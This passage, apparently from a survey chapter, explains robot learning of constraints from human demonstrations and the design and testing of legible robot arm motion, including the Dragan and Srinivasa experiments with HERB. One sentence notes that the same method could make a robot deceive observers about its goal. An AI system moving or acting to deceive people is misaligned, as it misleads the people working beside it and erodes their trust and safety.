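Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature, and adding them gradually:

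1. Start with no constraints.
2. For each candidate, compute what share of the trajectories expected under the current model it would rule out.
3. Leave out any candidate that a demonstrator violated, and pick the one that rules out the most.
4. Add it if it brings the model's predictions sufficiently closer to the demonstrations, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

They measure closeness in step 4 by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the predicted and observed distributions are identical. In this model, a new constraint raises the probability of each demonstration by the same factor, and the divergence falls by the logarithm of that factor. Their preferred threshold of 0.1 therefore means a constraint must rule out at least 9.5% of the trajectories the model currently expects.

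Finding the best combination of constraints is computationally very hard, but choosing them one at a time guarantees a minimum result. After *i* rounds, the chosen constraints rule out at least 1 − ((*i* − 1)/*i*)^*i* of the probability that the best *i* constraints would have ruled out. This minimum is 75% after two rounds and never falls below 63%, but meeting it doesn't show that the constraints are real.

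In the four-route example, forbidding the lowest-cost route reduces the divergence by 0.76, well above the threshold. Forbidding the cost-4 route then reduces it by another 0.17, so the algorithm would forbid that route too. With only three demonstrators, this second constraint is poorly supported. Even if the cost-4 route were open, there would be a 60% chance that none of the three took it, compared with 3% for twenty demonstrators. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, so someone with little data needs to set it higher.

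Scobee and Sastry found the same problem in a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where agents moved from one bottom corner to the other. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and some states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading right would hardly ever do anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, its predictions matched the data closely, but a large share of the constraints it inferred were false.

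They also tested it on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and estimated the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, marking only some of its squares but enough to make a path through any of them unlikely. It also wrongly marked three free squares. A lower threshold might have filled in the obstacle but caused more such mistakes.

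The formula holds exactly only when the outcome of each action is certain. On an icy path, people might keep well away from a drop in case they slip, and the program could mistake their safety margin for part of the forbidden area. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes and estimates the demonstrators' risk tolerance along with the constraints.

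### A ban or a large penalty

Inverse reinforcement learning could instead explain why demonstrators avoid the shortcut by giving it a penalty rather than a ban. In the example, a penalty of 3 on the shortcut makes the three demonstrations 8.4 times as likely, while a ban makes them 9.9 times as likely. The demonstrations are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the ban as under the penalty. A larger penalty would be even harder to distinguish from a ban.

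The difference between a penalty and a ban matters when the program uses what it has learned in a new task. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two paths. One has a reward of 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is safe and has a reward of 1. An expert takes the safe path, which a penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe state would explain. If the rewards in a new environment are 2.5 for the unsafe path and 0.5 for the safe one, the unsafe path is still worth 1 after the penalty, so the program takes it. With a ban on the unsafe state, the program would have taken the safe path.

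Yue and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds, where the reward for reaching the goal was 1 during learning and between 2 and 15 afterwards. Penalties took less data to learn than constraints, but in the new environments they led to unsafe behaviour, while the learned constraints kept the agent safe. Yue and colleagues also prove that learned constraints remain effective wherever an agent would gain by breaking them in both the old and the new environment.

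A ban is a cautious guess, though, and the demonstrations don't show that it is right. If people avoid the shortest route because it is muddy, a rescue robot should probably use it in an emergency, but it shouldn't if they avoid the route because the bridge has collapsed.

In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) question whether methods for learning constraints really differ from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. These methods usually subtract a penalty for violations from the agent's reward, and raise the weight of that penalty until the agent complies. If the program can already learn a penalty of any size, it doesn't need a separate weight. Hugessen and colleagues prove that learning constraints is then equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and report that the ordinary method does as well as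 the more complicated ones, or better, on simulated control tasks.

Yue and colleagues accept that penalties are easier to learn, but argue that constraints work better in new environments. This argument is weaker for *soft constraints*, which allow a limited amount of violation. Unlike a *hard constraint*, which rules out a state altogether, a soft one lets the agent visit the state if it compensates elsewhere. The learned cost then works much like a penalty, so the guarantee no longer holds, although the soft constraint still works better than a penalty when the rewards change.

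### Evidence from several tasks

A robot can avoid inferring false constraints by watching people pursue different goals in the same place. Part of the cost-4 route might lie on the best path to another destination, and a single demonstrator who walked that part would show that it was open. A teacher who wants to be understood can also walk there on purpose, as a later section describes.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, use the example of a kitchen, where people avoid breaking plates whether they are making toast or washing up. Their program looks for one constraint that explains what experts avoid across all the tasks. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different start and end points. From a single task, the program inferred walls that weren't there, which would have made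 more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining them didn't work either. When the program learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the maze.

Ten tasks were enough for a rough map, but identifying a constraint exactly can take far more. Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many different expert behaviours as there are combinations of state and action. In a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that is up to 648 behaviours. The experts also have to be optimal, and no expert's behaviour can be a mixture of the others'. They argue that a robot doesn't need this much, since it only has to know about places it would have a reason to go. If new tasks resemble the old ones, the number of tasks needed for safe behaviour on average grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible constraints.

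They still assume that the program knows the reward for every task. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), Lindner, Chen and colleagues drop this assumption by allowing only combinations of behaviours that demonstrators have already shown to be safe. They prove that this is safe and that inverse reinforcement learning can't offer the same guarantee. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to such combinations might do very badly at a new task.

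### Broken rules and uncertain ones

People sometimes break rules, which Scobee and Sastry's method cannot handle. If 99 demonstrators avoid the highest-reward route and one takes it, the algorithm must treat the route as open, even though the model predicts that 53 in 100 people would take an open one. A soft constraint fits much better. With a penalty of about 4.7, the model predicts that one person in 100 would take the route. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method by learning a penalty for each constraint.

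Soft constraints bring back some of the ambiguity, because a rare violation could mean that a rule is flexible or that the demonstrator made a mistake. In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) learn limits on the total violation over a whole trajectory. They suspect that if the experts performed poorly, their method would infer constraints that made the poor performance look optimal.

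In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort the demonstrations into groups and rank the groups from better to worse. The program then doesn't have to treat all the demonstrations as equally good, and it can infer that some violations are more serious than others.

Bayesian methods can also track how uncertain each constraint is. Suppose an observer initially gives each route in the example an independent 50% chance of being closed. After the three demonstrations, the probability of being closed is 92% for the lowest-cost route and 62% for the cost-4 route. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm would treat both closures as certain. A robot that kept the probabilities could use the cost-4 route unless a mistake would be serious. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion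 Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) describes how to plan this way when the demonstrations leave several constraints possible.

Alternatively, the robot could ask for a demonstration that would resolve its uncertainty about a constraint. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that choosing demonstrations where the program is most uncertain leads to more accurate constraints from far fewer demonstrations. This approach requires someone to be available to give them.

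### Robots and recorded traffic

A robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so a program can't check them one by one like squares on a grid. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* usually represents the constraint with a neural network instead. The program alternates between training an agent to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraint and changing the constraint to forbid what the agent does but the experts don't. During training, the agent may break the real constraint many times, which is dangerous outside a simulator.

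Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn constraints from safe demonstrations alone. They first use the demonstrations to learn a model of how the robot moves. Their program then generates small changes to the expert's actions and keeps those that would have earned more reward, counting estimated future reward. If the expert was optimal, these changes must violate a constraint, so the program trains the network to forbid them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already treated trajectories that outperformed the demonstrations as unsafe, but their method required a model of the robot's motion in advance.

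In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas that Zhang and colleagues' program learned overlapped with the real ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method they tested, which also learned from demonstrations that might have been unsafe, scored 0.43. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with that earlier method. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 per thousand steps, a rate that would still be alarming near people. The program must also be given the reward, and it can go wrong where its model of the robot's movement is inaccurate.

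Avoiding violations can also make a robot too cautious to do its job well. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) therefore weigh an action's likely reward against its estimated safety, and accept some steps that might be unsafe.

*DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns soft constraints from drone footage of real traffic. It scores each change in a car's position and motion, with lower scores for changes more typical of the recorded drivers. A planner then looks for efficient routes whose scores all stay below a limit. The planner also obeys constraints the researchers wrote themselves, such as a top speed of 13.9 m/s and a gap of at least 10 metres to the car in front.

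Geng and colleagues report that their planner never violated the learned constraint, but it was built to obey that constraint, so this doesn't show that human drivers follow it. Nobody has a list of drivers' unwritten rules to check it against, whereas Zhang and colleagues could compare their results with the real walls of a maze. The program also learns what drivers typically do without accounting for whether they had a reason to do anything else. A manoeuvre might get a bad score because drivers avoid it, or just because it would rarely have helped them get where they were going.

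## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

The taxi drivers did nothing to help the program that later learned from their routes, but a robot working next to a person can choose its movements partly for what the person will infer from them. Suppose they are clearing a table with two objects left on it. If the person can tell early which object the robot is reaching for, she can take the other one without waiting for the arm or getting in its way.

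Many roboticists had assumed that a robot's intentions would be clear as long as it moved in the way people expected. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) argue that legible motion and predictable motion are different and often conflict. For example, a woman's friends would expect her diary to be in her usual scrawl, but she writes more carefully when a stranger has to read her note.

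### Two inferences and two scores

An observer who knows the robot's goal can infer what trajectory to expect, and motion that matches this expectation is predictable. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the trajectory.

Both scores start from the cost function that the observer expects the robot to minimise. For predictability, Dragan and Srinivasa use the exponential from the noisily rational model, with λ = 1:

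predictability = exp(−cost)

The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal over the course of the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(real goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) is a weight that makes early moments count for more, because a robot gains little by making its goal obvious when the person no longer has time to act on it. One simple choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. With this weight, the first half counts three times as much as the second.

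In the earlier example, the hand starts at (0, 0), the right-hand object is at (1, 4), the left-hand object is at (−1, 4), and cost is path length. Suppose the hand goes to the right-hand object by way of (1.5, 2), swinging out to the right of the object before coming back to it. This lengthens the path from 4.12 to 4.56 units, or about 11%. The figures in the table are for a hand that moves up the tabletop at a steady rate.

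| Share of the time | Straight path | Probability of the right goal | Bent path | Probability of the right goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| A quarter | (0.25, 1) | 0.54 | (0.75, 1) | 0.61 |
| Half | (0.5, 2) | 0.61 | (1.5, 2) | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | (0.75, 3) | 0.73 | (1.25, 3) | 0.81 |
| All | (1, 4) | 0.88 | (1, 4) | 0.88 |

An observer watching the bent path is as confident about the goal after a quarter of the time as she would be halfway along the straight path. By halfway, the hand has made a detour of 0.44 units if the goal is the right-hand object, but 1.58 units if it is the left-hand one. The robot takes the smaller detour to make the left-hand object a much worse explanation of its motion. Bending the path raises its legibility score from 0.58 to 0.65 and lowers its predictability score from 0.016 to 0.010.

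### Computing what the observer believes

To score a path, the program needs the observer's belief at every moment. Dragan and Srinivasa compute it with the shortcut described earlier, in which the cheapest trajectory stands in for all the others. The shortcut comes from an approximation called Laplace's method. In her doctoral thesis, Dragan (2015) sets out the steps:

1. Find the cheapest trajectory from the hand's current position to the goal.
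2. Estimate how quickly the cost rises as other trajectories depart from it. The cheapest trajectory is at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero, so the curvature of the valley is enough for a good estimate nearby.
3. With this estimate, exp(−cost) forms a bell curve around the cheapest trajectory. A standard formula gives the total under the curve from its height, which is exp(−lowest cost), and its width, which depends on the curvature.

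The width drops out of the comparison if it is the same for every goal. This happens when the cost is quadratic, as in Dragan and Srinivasa's own examples, where the cost is half the square of the hand's speed, added up over the whole movement. This cost is lowest when the hand moves in a straight line at constant speed. Path length isn't quadratic, so the probabilities in the table are a rougher approximation.

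The cost of the path so far also cancels out, because it adds the same amount to the detour for every goal. In this model, the observer's belief therefore depends only on where the hand is now, not on how it got there. This keeps the calculation simple but causes problems when the robot exaggerates its motion.

### Improving a trajectory step by step

Once a program can score trajectories, it can search for better ones. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa do this by *functional gradient ascent*, which improves a whole trajectory by small adjustments:

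1. Start with the most predictable trajectory, which in the example is the straight line.
2. For each point on it, find the direction in which a small shift would most increase the observer's belief in the real goal.
3. Scale the shift by the weight f(t), so that early moments have more influence.
4. Move the points, spreading each shift along the rest of the trajectory to keep it smooth, and return to step 2.

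The best direction to move a point is one that lowers the remaining cost to the real goal and raises the remaining cost to the alternatives. Halfway along the straight path in the example, that direction is about five units to the right for every unit forward. The adjustment is largest where the observer is undecided and shrinks as she becomes convinced.

The resulting path swings out to the right, which an animator would recognise as exaggeration, one of Disney's 12 principles of animation. Other roboticists had deliberately built such principles into their robots' movements. Dragan and Srinivasa's program exaggerates because moving away from the left-hand object is the most efficient way to rule that object out. The program contains neither an instruction to exaggerate nor a description of exaggeration.

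The right amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. If the objects in the example were half as far apart, the observer's belief in the right-hand one halfway along the straight path would be only 0.53 instead of 0.61, so the hand would have to swing out further to make its goal equally clear. A short reach also needs more exaggeration. Shrinking the whole scene by half reduces the halfway belief to 0.55, because changing direction now takes less extra movement and the left-hand object remains a plausible goal for longer. With three objects in a row, the best path to the middle one is straight, since leaning to either side would suggest one of the others.

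The search can also end at a trajectory that no small change would improve, even though a quite different one would score higher. Starting from the predictable trajectory doesn't prevent this.

A robot could use the same method to mislead people. It could deceive an observer by moving in a way that lowers their belief in its real goal instead of raising it, or be deliberately ambiguous by making the goals seem equally likely. Dragan calls deception the most direct extension of the work.

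### When exaggeration goes too far

The program may never stop exaggerating the motion. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and their squared-speed cost, moving any point on the trajectory further in the direction from the other goal towards the real one always raises the legibility score. The gain becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so the hand swings out further and further as the program runs.

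The model allows this because the path so far, however wasteful, counts equally against both objects and so doesn't affect the comparison between them. The same thing happened when the hand slid sideways along the edge of the table. A person watching might instead conclude that the robot was broken, or that it was reaching for neither object.

The example shows how this changes the best path. Suppose the observer also considers "something else", which explains any path as well as one of the objects would explain a path with a 3-unit detour. She initially gives it a probability of only about 2%. The table compares her belief halfway through the movement with that of an observer who considers only the two objects.

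| Halfway point | Extra path length | Right goal, two objects only | Right goal, with "something else" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | 0% | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| (1.5, 2) | 11% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| (2, 2) | 23% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| (3, 2) | 56% | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| (5, 2) | 139% | 0.86 | 0.06 |

For the observer with only two explanations, exaggerating the motion more always makes the goal clearer. For the other observer, a path 56% longer than necessary is no clearer than the straight one, and when the path is 139% longer, she thinks it very unlikely that the robot is reaching for either object.

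Dragan and Srinivasa cap the trajectory's cost and let the program exaggerate the motion only below that cap, rather than adding "something else" to the model. They call the permitted trajectories a *trust region*, because the model of the observer is trustworthy only there. In the example, a cap of about 20% extra length would keep the hand close to the best of these paths, whichever observer was watching.

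While the trajectory's cost is below the cap, the program improves the trajectory as before. Once the cost reaches the cap, the program removes the part of each step that would raise it further and corrects any small overshoot. The trajectory can still change shape, but without exceeding the cap. In effect, the program is now maximising legibility minus a penalty for unpredictability.

Dragan explains that the cap makes up for the missing explanation, "something else". It keeps the whole trajectory, and therefore every part of it, from being too inefficient, so the observer never sees enough waste to make "something else" very likely. The program avoids very strange movements but still can't predict what people would think of them, because the cap doesn't improve its model of the observer.

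### Testing the two scores on people

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested whether people's reactions match the scores. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants watched videos of a character reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. The character was a dot, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human. For each character, the researchers designed one path with a higher predictability score and another with a higher legibility score.

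To rule out other explanations, the researchers kept HERB's elbow, fingers and timing the same on both paths. They also cropped out the human actor's head so that viewers couldn't follow the actor's gaze, and slowed the videos down so that differences in viewers' reaction times would matter less.

To measure predictability, the researchers told people the goal, asked them to imagine the movement and draw it, and then showed them both videos. People rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched what they had imagined. To measure legibility, they showed other participants one video each and asked them to stop it as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the earlier they came.

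Overall, the predictable paths matched people's expectations better, by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. The legible paths averaged 6.75 for legibility, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's responses on each measure.

Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer. The paths may also have been too similar. HERB's legible path had a theoretical legibility score of 0.67 and its predictable path 0.63, so even a perfect model would have predicted only a modest difference.

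The scores also worked better for some characters than for others. They succeeded most clearly on both measures for the dot, which people expected to move in a straight line. The 2014 paper reports that the predictable path also matched expectations better for the human, but the p-value given is 0.28, far from significant. This might be a misprint. The overall result doesn't depend on this comparison, but the evidence on predictability is secure only for the dot.

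The legible path also helped less when a human made it. Viewers usually guessed the goal correctly, but they took longer to decide. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd reach makes them hesitate. If so, a human, or perhaps a very humanlike robot, should exaggerate the motion less than a dot should.

For HERB, the prediction about expectations failed. People found its legible path at least as close to what they had imagined as the supposedly predictable one. Some had drawn straight lines, but others had drawn paths that swung out to the right, much like the legible one. The researchers then asked five more people to describe how HERB would move and why, and got five different answers:

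- HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come in from the right to avoid knocking over the other object.
- HERB would also come in from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- HERB would move one joint at a time, so its hand would follow two straight lines with a corner between them.
- HERB would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- HERB would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

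The first two people expected something like the legible path because they thought HERB would avoid the other object as an obstacle, whereas the legibility program avoids it only because it is a possible goal. If there is a wall on the right that nobody would mistake for a goal, the program moves the hand closer to the wall than people would expect, to make clear that it isn't reaching for the object on the left.

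All five people may well have expected HERB to be efficient, but they disagreed about what would be efficient for a robot with that body. No single cost function could therefore have matched all their expectations.

Dragan reports a later test in which 16 people first watched HERB reach for an object in a different place. About 70% of them then chose the predictable path as closer to what they expected. The thesis gives a p-value of 0.025, but that doesn't fit such a small group. If people chose at random, at least 11 out of 16 would pick the predictable path about one time in ten. The test is weak evidence that one example helps people form the right expectation.

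### Testing the cap

Dragan and Srinivasa next tested the program that generates legible motion, using only the dot. They made seven videos, one of the predictable path and six of optimised paths with the squared-speed cost capped at 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. These numbers are meaningful only for that scene. The researchers expected legibility to rise with the cap at first, then fall once the movement became too strange.

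Of 320 people recruited online, 297 gave usable responses. Each watched one 28-second video and stopped it when sure of the goal, as in the first experiment. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable path. The choice of cap accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, ten times as much as the choice of path did in the first experiment. The second result is probably a fairer measure of what exaggeration can do when the researchers have the right cost function, although a dot on a screen is close to the easiest possible case.

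The average score was highest at a cap of 40. The researchers predicted that it would fall at higher caps, but it didn't fall significantly, even at 320. On this evidence alone, extreme exaggeration would bring no further benefit but would do no harm.

The individual scores, however, were split on the most exaggerated paths. Almost everyone stopped the video either near the beginning or right at the end. Some viewers inferred the goal from the strong initial lean to the right, and the others waited until the dot arrived. Because people chose when to answer, the score couldn't show how confusing the middle of the movement was.

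So the researchers ran a follow-up with 90 people, who watched exactly half of a movement and then had to guess the goal. They also rated their confidence and how strongly they believed the dot was heading for neither object. The researchers compared the predictable path with the paths capped at 40 and 320. To combine confidence with accuracy, they counted confidence in a wrong answer as negative.

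Confidence differed significantly between the three paths and was highest at a cap of 40. People who saw the path with a cap of 320 also believed much more strongly that the dot was going for neither object (p < 0.001). This result is the best evidence for the trust region, because it shows people turning to an explanation that the model leaves out.

The 2013 and 2014 papers both report a significant difference in the direct comparison of confidence at 40 and 320, but print a p-value of 0.45. The reported test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, would give a p-value of about 0.02, so the 0.45 is probably an error. Even without this comparison, the overall test across the three paths (p = 0.03) and the result for "neither object" support the trust region.

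The experiments therefore support using a cap but don't establish its exact value. The average score barely changed over a wide range of caps, so a somewhat wrong choice would probably do little harm. It would be sensible to set the cap near the point where legibility stops improving, since going further makes the robot's path less efficient and its behaviour stranger without making its goal clearer.

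### What each observer expects

The method depends on knowing the cost function that the observer expects the robot to minimise. If the robot uses the wrong one, it will mispredict what people infer from its motion. For example, a person who expects HERB to swing its hand round to avoid knocking things over could expect the same swing on the way to either object, and would learn less from it than the model predicts.

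A robot could learn the cost by inverse reinforcement learning if the observer demonstrated how she expected it to move. Taxi drivers provided thousands of demonstrations while working, but few people would want to guide a robot's arm through that many reaches. An arm with several joints also has far more possible trajectories to compare than a road map has routes. Researchers have made this learning manageable by requiring the demonstrations to be better than similar trajectories rather than all trajectories, or by restricting the trajectories that the robot considers.

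Alternatively, people could learn how the robot moves. Dragan studied this by showing people HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table. Before and after this training, she asked them to pick out HERB's real movement from three videos. They improved but still made mistakes, and the training didn't help when the bottle was in a position they hadn't seen.

She then changed the cost so that HERB moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, which is the opposite of how people reach. This motion never became as predictable as the original, even when people saw more than twice as many examples. Familiarity can help people predict a robot's motion, but it works best when the robot already moves fairly naturally.

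It can also make people too trusting. In another study, Dragan asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while still feeling sure that the arm wouldn't hit them. The arm could reach 45 inches, but even before the training they stood about 33 inches away on average. After the training they moved about 7 inches closer, and half of them stood too close to be safe. The increase in the number of people standing too close was not quite statistically significant. Dragan suggests that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it keeps people at a distance.

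Other researchers have tried to avoid specifying the expected cost at all. Grizou describes a project in which a robot and a person do a task together and the robot gets a reward when they finish quickly. The person can start her part sooner if she recognises the robot's intention early, so the robot learns to move more legibly.

Even with the right cost function, a robot may not be able to compute the observer's belief quickly enough, because it needs the lowest remaining cost to every goal from every point on its path. With the squared-speed cost, a simple formula gives these values, and the program can optimise the movement of a seven-joint arm in real time. No such formula exists once the arm has to avoid obstacles. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a crude estimate might be good enough, since the robot only has to get the observer's inference right, not the costs themselves.

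The simple formula's squared-speed cost has a drawback for a real arm. It favours turning every joint at a steady rate, which doesn't generally move the hand in a straight line. *Generating Legible Motion* reports good results on HERB's arm but warns that they might not carry over to other tasks, especially with robots whose arms are less like a human's. The model also assumes that the observer can see the robot's whole movement, but a swing to the right is much less informative to someone watching from the side. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa set out to remove this assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*.

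## Legible motion in clutter, in shared work and from learned planners

The people who judged HERB's reaches online only had to watch a video and name the goal. A person working beside a robot has her own part of the job to do, sees the arm from wherever she is standing, and usually has more than two objects in front of her. Researchers have tested legible motion under each of these conditions, though mostly one at a time.

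### Filling tea orders with a robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the matching colour. The person could start as soon as they knew which cup the robot was reaching for.

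Each participant did the task once with predictable motion, once with legible motion and once with *functional motion*, which reaches the goal without hitting anything but needn't be efficient. A functional planner tries random arm positions and links those it can safely move between, until it has a path to the cup.

Each round had four orders, and the third was the main test. The robot took two cups from the front and then two from the back, so people could work out the second and fourth cups by elimination. The first was easy to infer because the front cups were far enough apart that predictable motion soon revealed the goal. The third was harder because the back cups were closer together and further from the robot.

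The researchers measured how long people took to name the right cup or reach for the right ingredients. On the third order, this took 33% less time with legible than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 people were faster. On the first order, legible motion had no advantage over predictable motion. People were by far the slowest with functional motion, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths, so functional motion would probably do better on average.

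It is less clear whether legible motion sped up the whole task. The average time was lower than with predictable motion, but not significantly (p = 0.27). In the videos, some people guessed the cup early and then lost time looking back at the robot to check. However, 15 of the 18 people finished sooner with legible motion, and there would be only about a 0.4% chance of at least that many doing so if the motion made no difference. The reported degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis treated each person's three rounds as coming from different people, which can hide a small but consistent gain.

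Twelve people preferred the legible motion overall. They also tended to rate it as more *predictable* than the predictable motion. Some called the predictable motion inefficient or wrongly remembered it as starting towards the other cup. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people rationalise, deciding afterwards that they had expected whichever motion was easy to work with. Their evidence is the small follow-up test described in the last section. If they are right, researchers can't find out what people expected of a robot by asking them after they have worked with it.

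People also found reasons for the functional motion, although a random search had produced it. Some thought the robot was searching for the right cup, and one said it had tricked them. Viewers of the maze films similarly explained an alien's detours by assuming it had an extra goal.

### Watching from the side

A swing to the right is hard to see from the side because the hand moves towards or away from the observer. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore apply the legibility formula to the flat picture that the observer sees. Their program projects the objects and the robot's path onto that picture and measures the path's cost there.

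In one of their tests, the observer looked from the side, only 9° above the table. From there, the farther of two objects appears slightly higher in the picture. Ignoring perspective, moving the hand one unit away from the observer raises it in the picture only as much as lifting it 0.16 units. The robot can therefore show that it is going to the farther object by lifting its hand instead of swinging it sideways. The lift is clearer from the side but less clear to someone with a full view of the scene.

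When a dot replaced the arm, the adapted motion was significantly more legible across 196 online responses (p = 0.04). But it also created a new problem, as several viewers thought the dot was changing goals when it came down towards its goal.

The researchers then tested a simulated arm with seven joints, collecting 278 responses from two viewpoints. People identified the goal 44% of the time with the adapted motion and 20% with the ordinary legible motion. If this test used two bottles, as the paper's examples do, random guessing would have been right half the time, so the ordinary motion misled people and the adapted motion only stopped misleading most of them. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that changing the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest that the robot could also use its head and torso.

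Sometimes an obstacle hides the robot for part of its movement. In the model, the observer then estimates the robot's position from where and how long ago it disappeared. Nothing the robot does while hidden can change her estimate, so the program exaggerates the motion only in the visible parts and plans a more direct route through the hidden one.

To test this, the researchers showed people a dot passing through a hidden area with a small window in it. The program's path went past the window, while the ordinary legible path missed it. In 94 responses, the path past the window was significantly more legible (p = 0.01). The difference was largest in the middle of the movement and nearly vanished once the dot came back into view. This fits the model's assumption that belief depends on where the robot is now, not on how it got there.

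### Twenty objects on a table

A robot exaggerates by moving away from the wrong object, but in a cluttered scene that can take it towards another wrong object. Suppose the earlier example has a third object at (3, 4), to the right of the real goal at (1, 4). The bent path through (1.5, 2) made the goal clearer with two objects, but now it starts along the straight line to the third. Halfway through the movement, an observer with λ = 1 gives the third object a probability of 0.54 and the real goal only 0.35. She would have given the real goal 0.41 if the robot had taken the straight path to it.

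In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested legible motion with 40 people who watched Baxter robots in person. The robots reached for one of five objects in a row or one of 20 in a cluttered arrangement, but stopped partway. The participants then ranked their guesses about the goal, and the researchers scored each guess by its distance from the right object.

They compared their own planner with one by Bodden and colleagues, not with Dragan and Srinivasa's. Bodden's planner assumes that people expect the goal to be whichever object is nearest the hand. It keeps the hand high until it is above the goal and then lowers it. Their own planner uses a *potential field*, in which the target pulls the hand towards it and the other objects push it away. The strength of the push depends on how cluttered the scene is and how close each object is to the straight path.

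People guessed significantly worse in clutter with both planners (p < 0.0001). Some of that drop would occur with any planner, because a random guess is right one time in five with five objects and one time in 20 with 20. Comparing the planners is more informative. There was no significant difference between them with five objects, but with 20, people guessed better with the potential field at both the first stop (p < 0.0001) and the second (p < 0.05).

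Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues show that a test with few objects can miss a difference that appears with many. They also say they have conclusively shown that solutions for simple scenes don't extend to cluttered ones, but they tested only two planners and one cluttered arrangement, which isn't enough to establish that in general.

Neither planner did well in clutter. Many participants found sharp turns confusing and recommended straight lines. The researchers suggest measuring how well people can read each other's movements in the same clutter, which would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the robot and how much from the scene.

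### Legibility scores and people's guesses

Schmidt-Wolf and colleagues chose Bodden's planner because its score had done best in a comparison, *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022). Researchers who propose a legibility score usually generate a trajectory with that score and test it against one from another method. Comparing ten scores in pairs this way would take 45 experiments, and each would cover only the trajectories that the two methods produced.

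Wallkotter and colleagues instead designed eight trajectories by hand and filmed a real arm performing them. They recruited 640 people online and showed each one trajectory, first a quarter of it, then half, three quarters and all of it. After each clip, people guessed which of three objects the arm was reaching for. The share of correct guesses was a measure of legibility that didn't depend on any of the scores.

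They then checked whether the ten scores ranked the clips in the same order as people's guesses did. A perfect match would give a correlation of 1, but most were around 0.5 in size. The strongest correlation came from a method that computes its score from people's guesses, so it doesn't really predict them.

The scores designed for reinforcement learning had negative correlations because they include a penalty for path length. A clip that shows more of the movement contains a longer path, but it also makes the goal easier to guess. Since people generally guess better towards the end of a movement, even a score that only counted seconds would probably correlate with their accuracy. A correlation of 0.5 may therefore overstate how well a score distinguishes a clear trajectory from a confusing one.

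In a further test, 102 people watched a simulated arm move halfway to one of four cubes. They each saw two trajectories from one of three angles. The angle affected their guesses, but it doesn't change most of the legibility scores. Dragan and Srinivasa's score was higher for the straight trajectory, but people found the other one more legible. Nikolaidis and colleagues' score does account for the angle, but it builds on Dragan and Srinivasa's formula and also did worse than some of the other scores.

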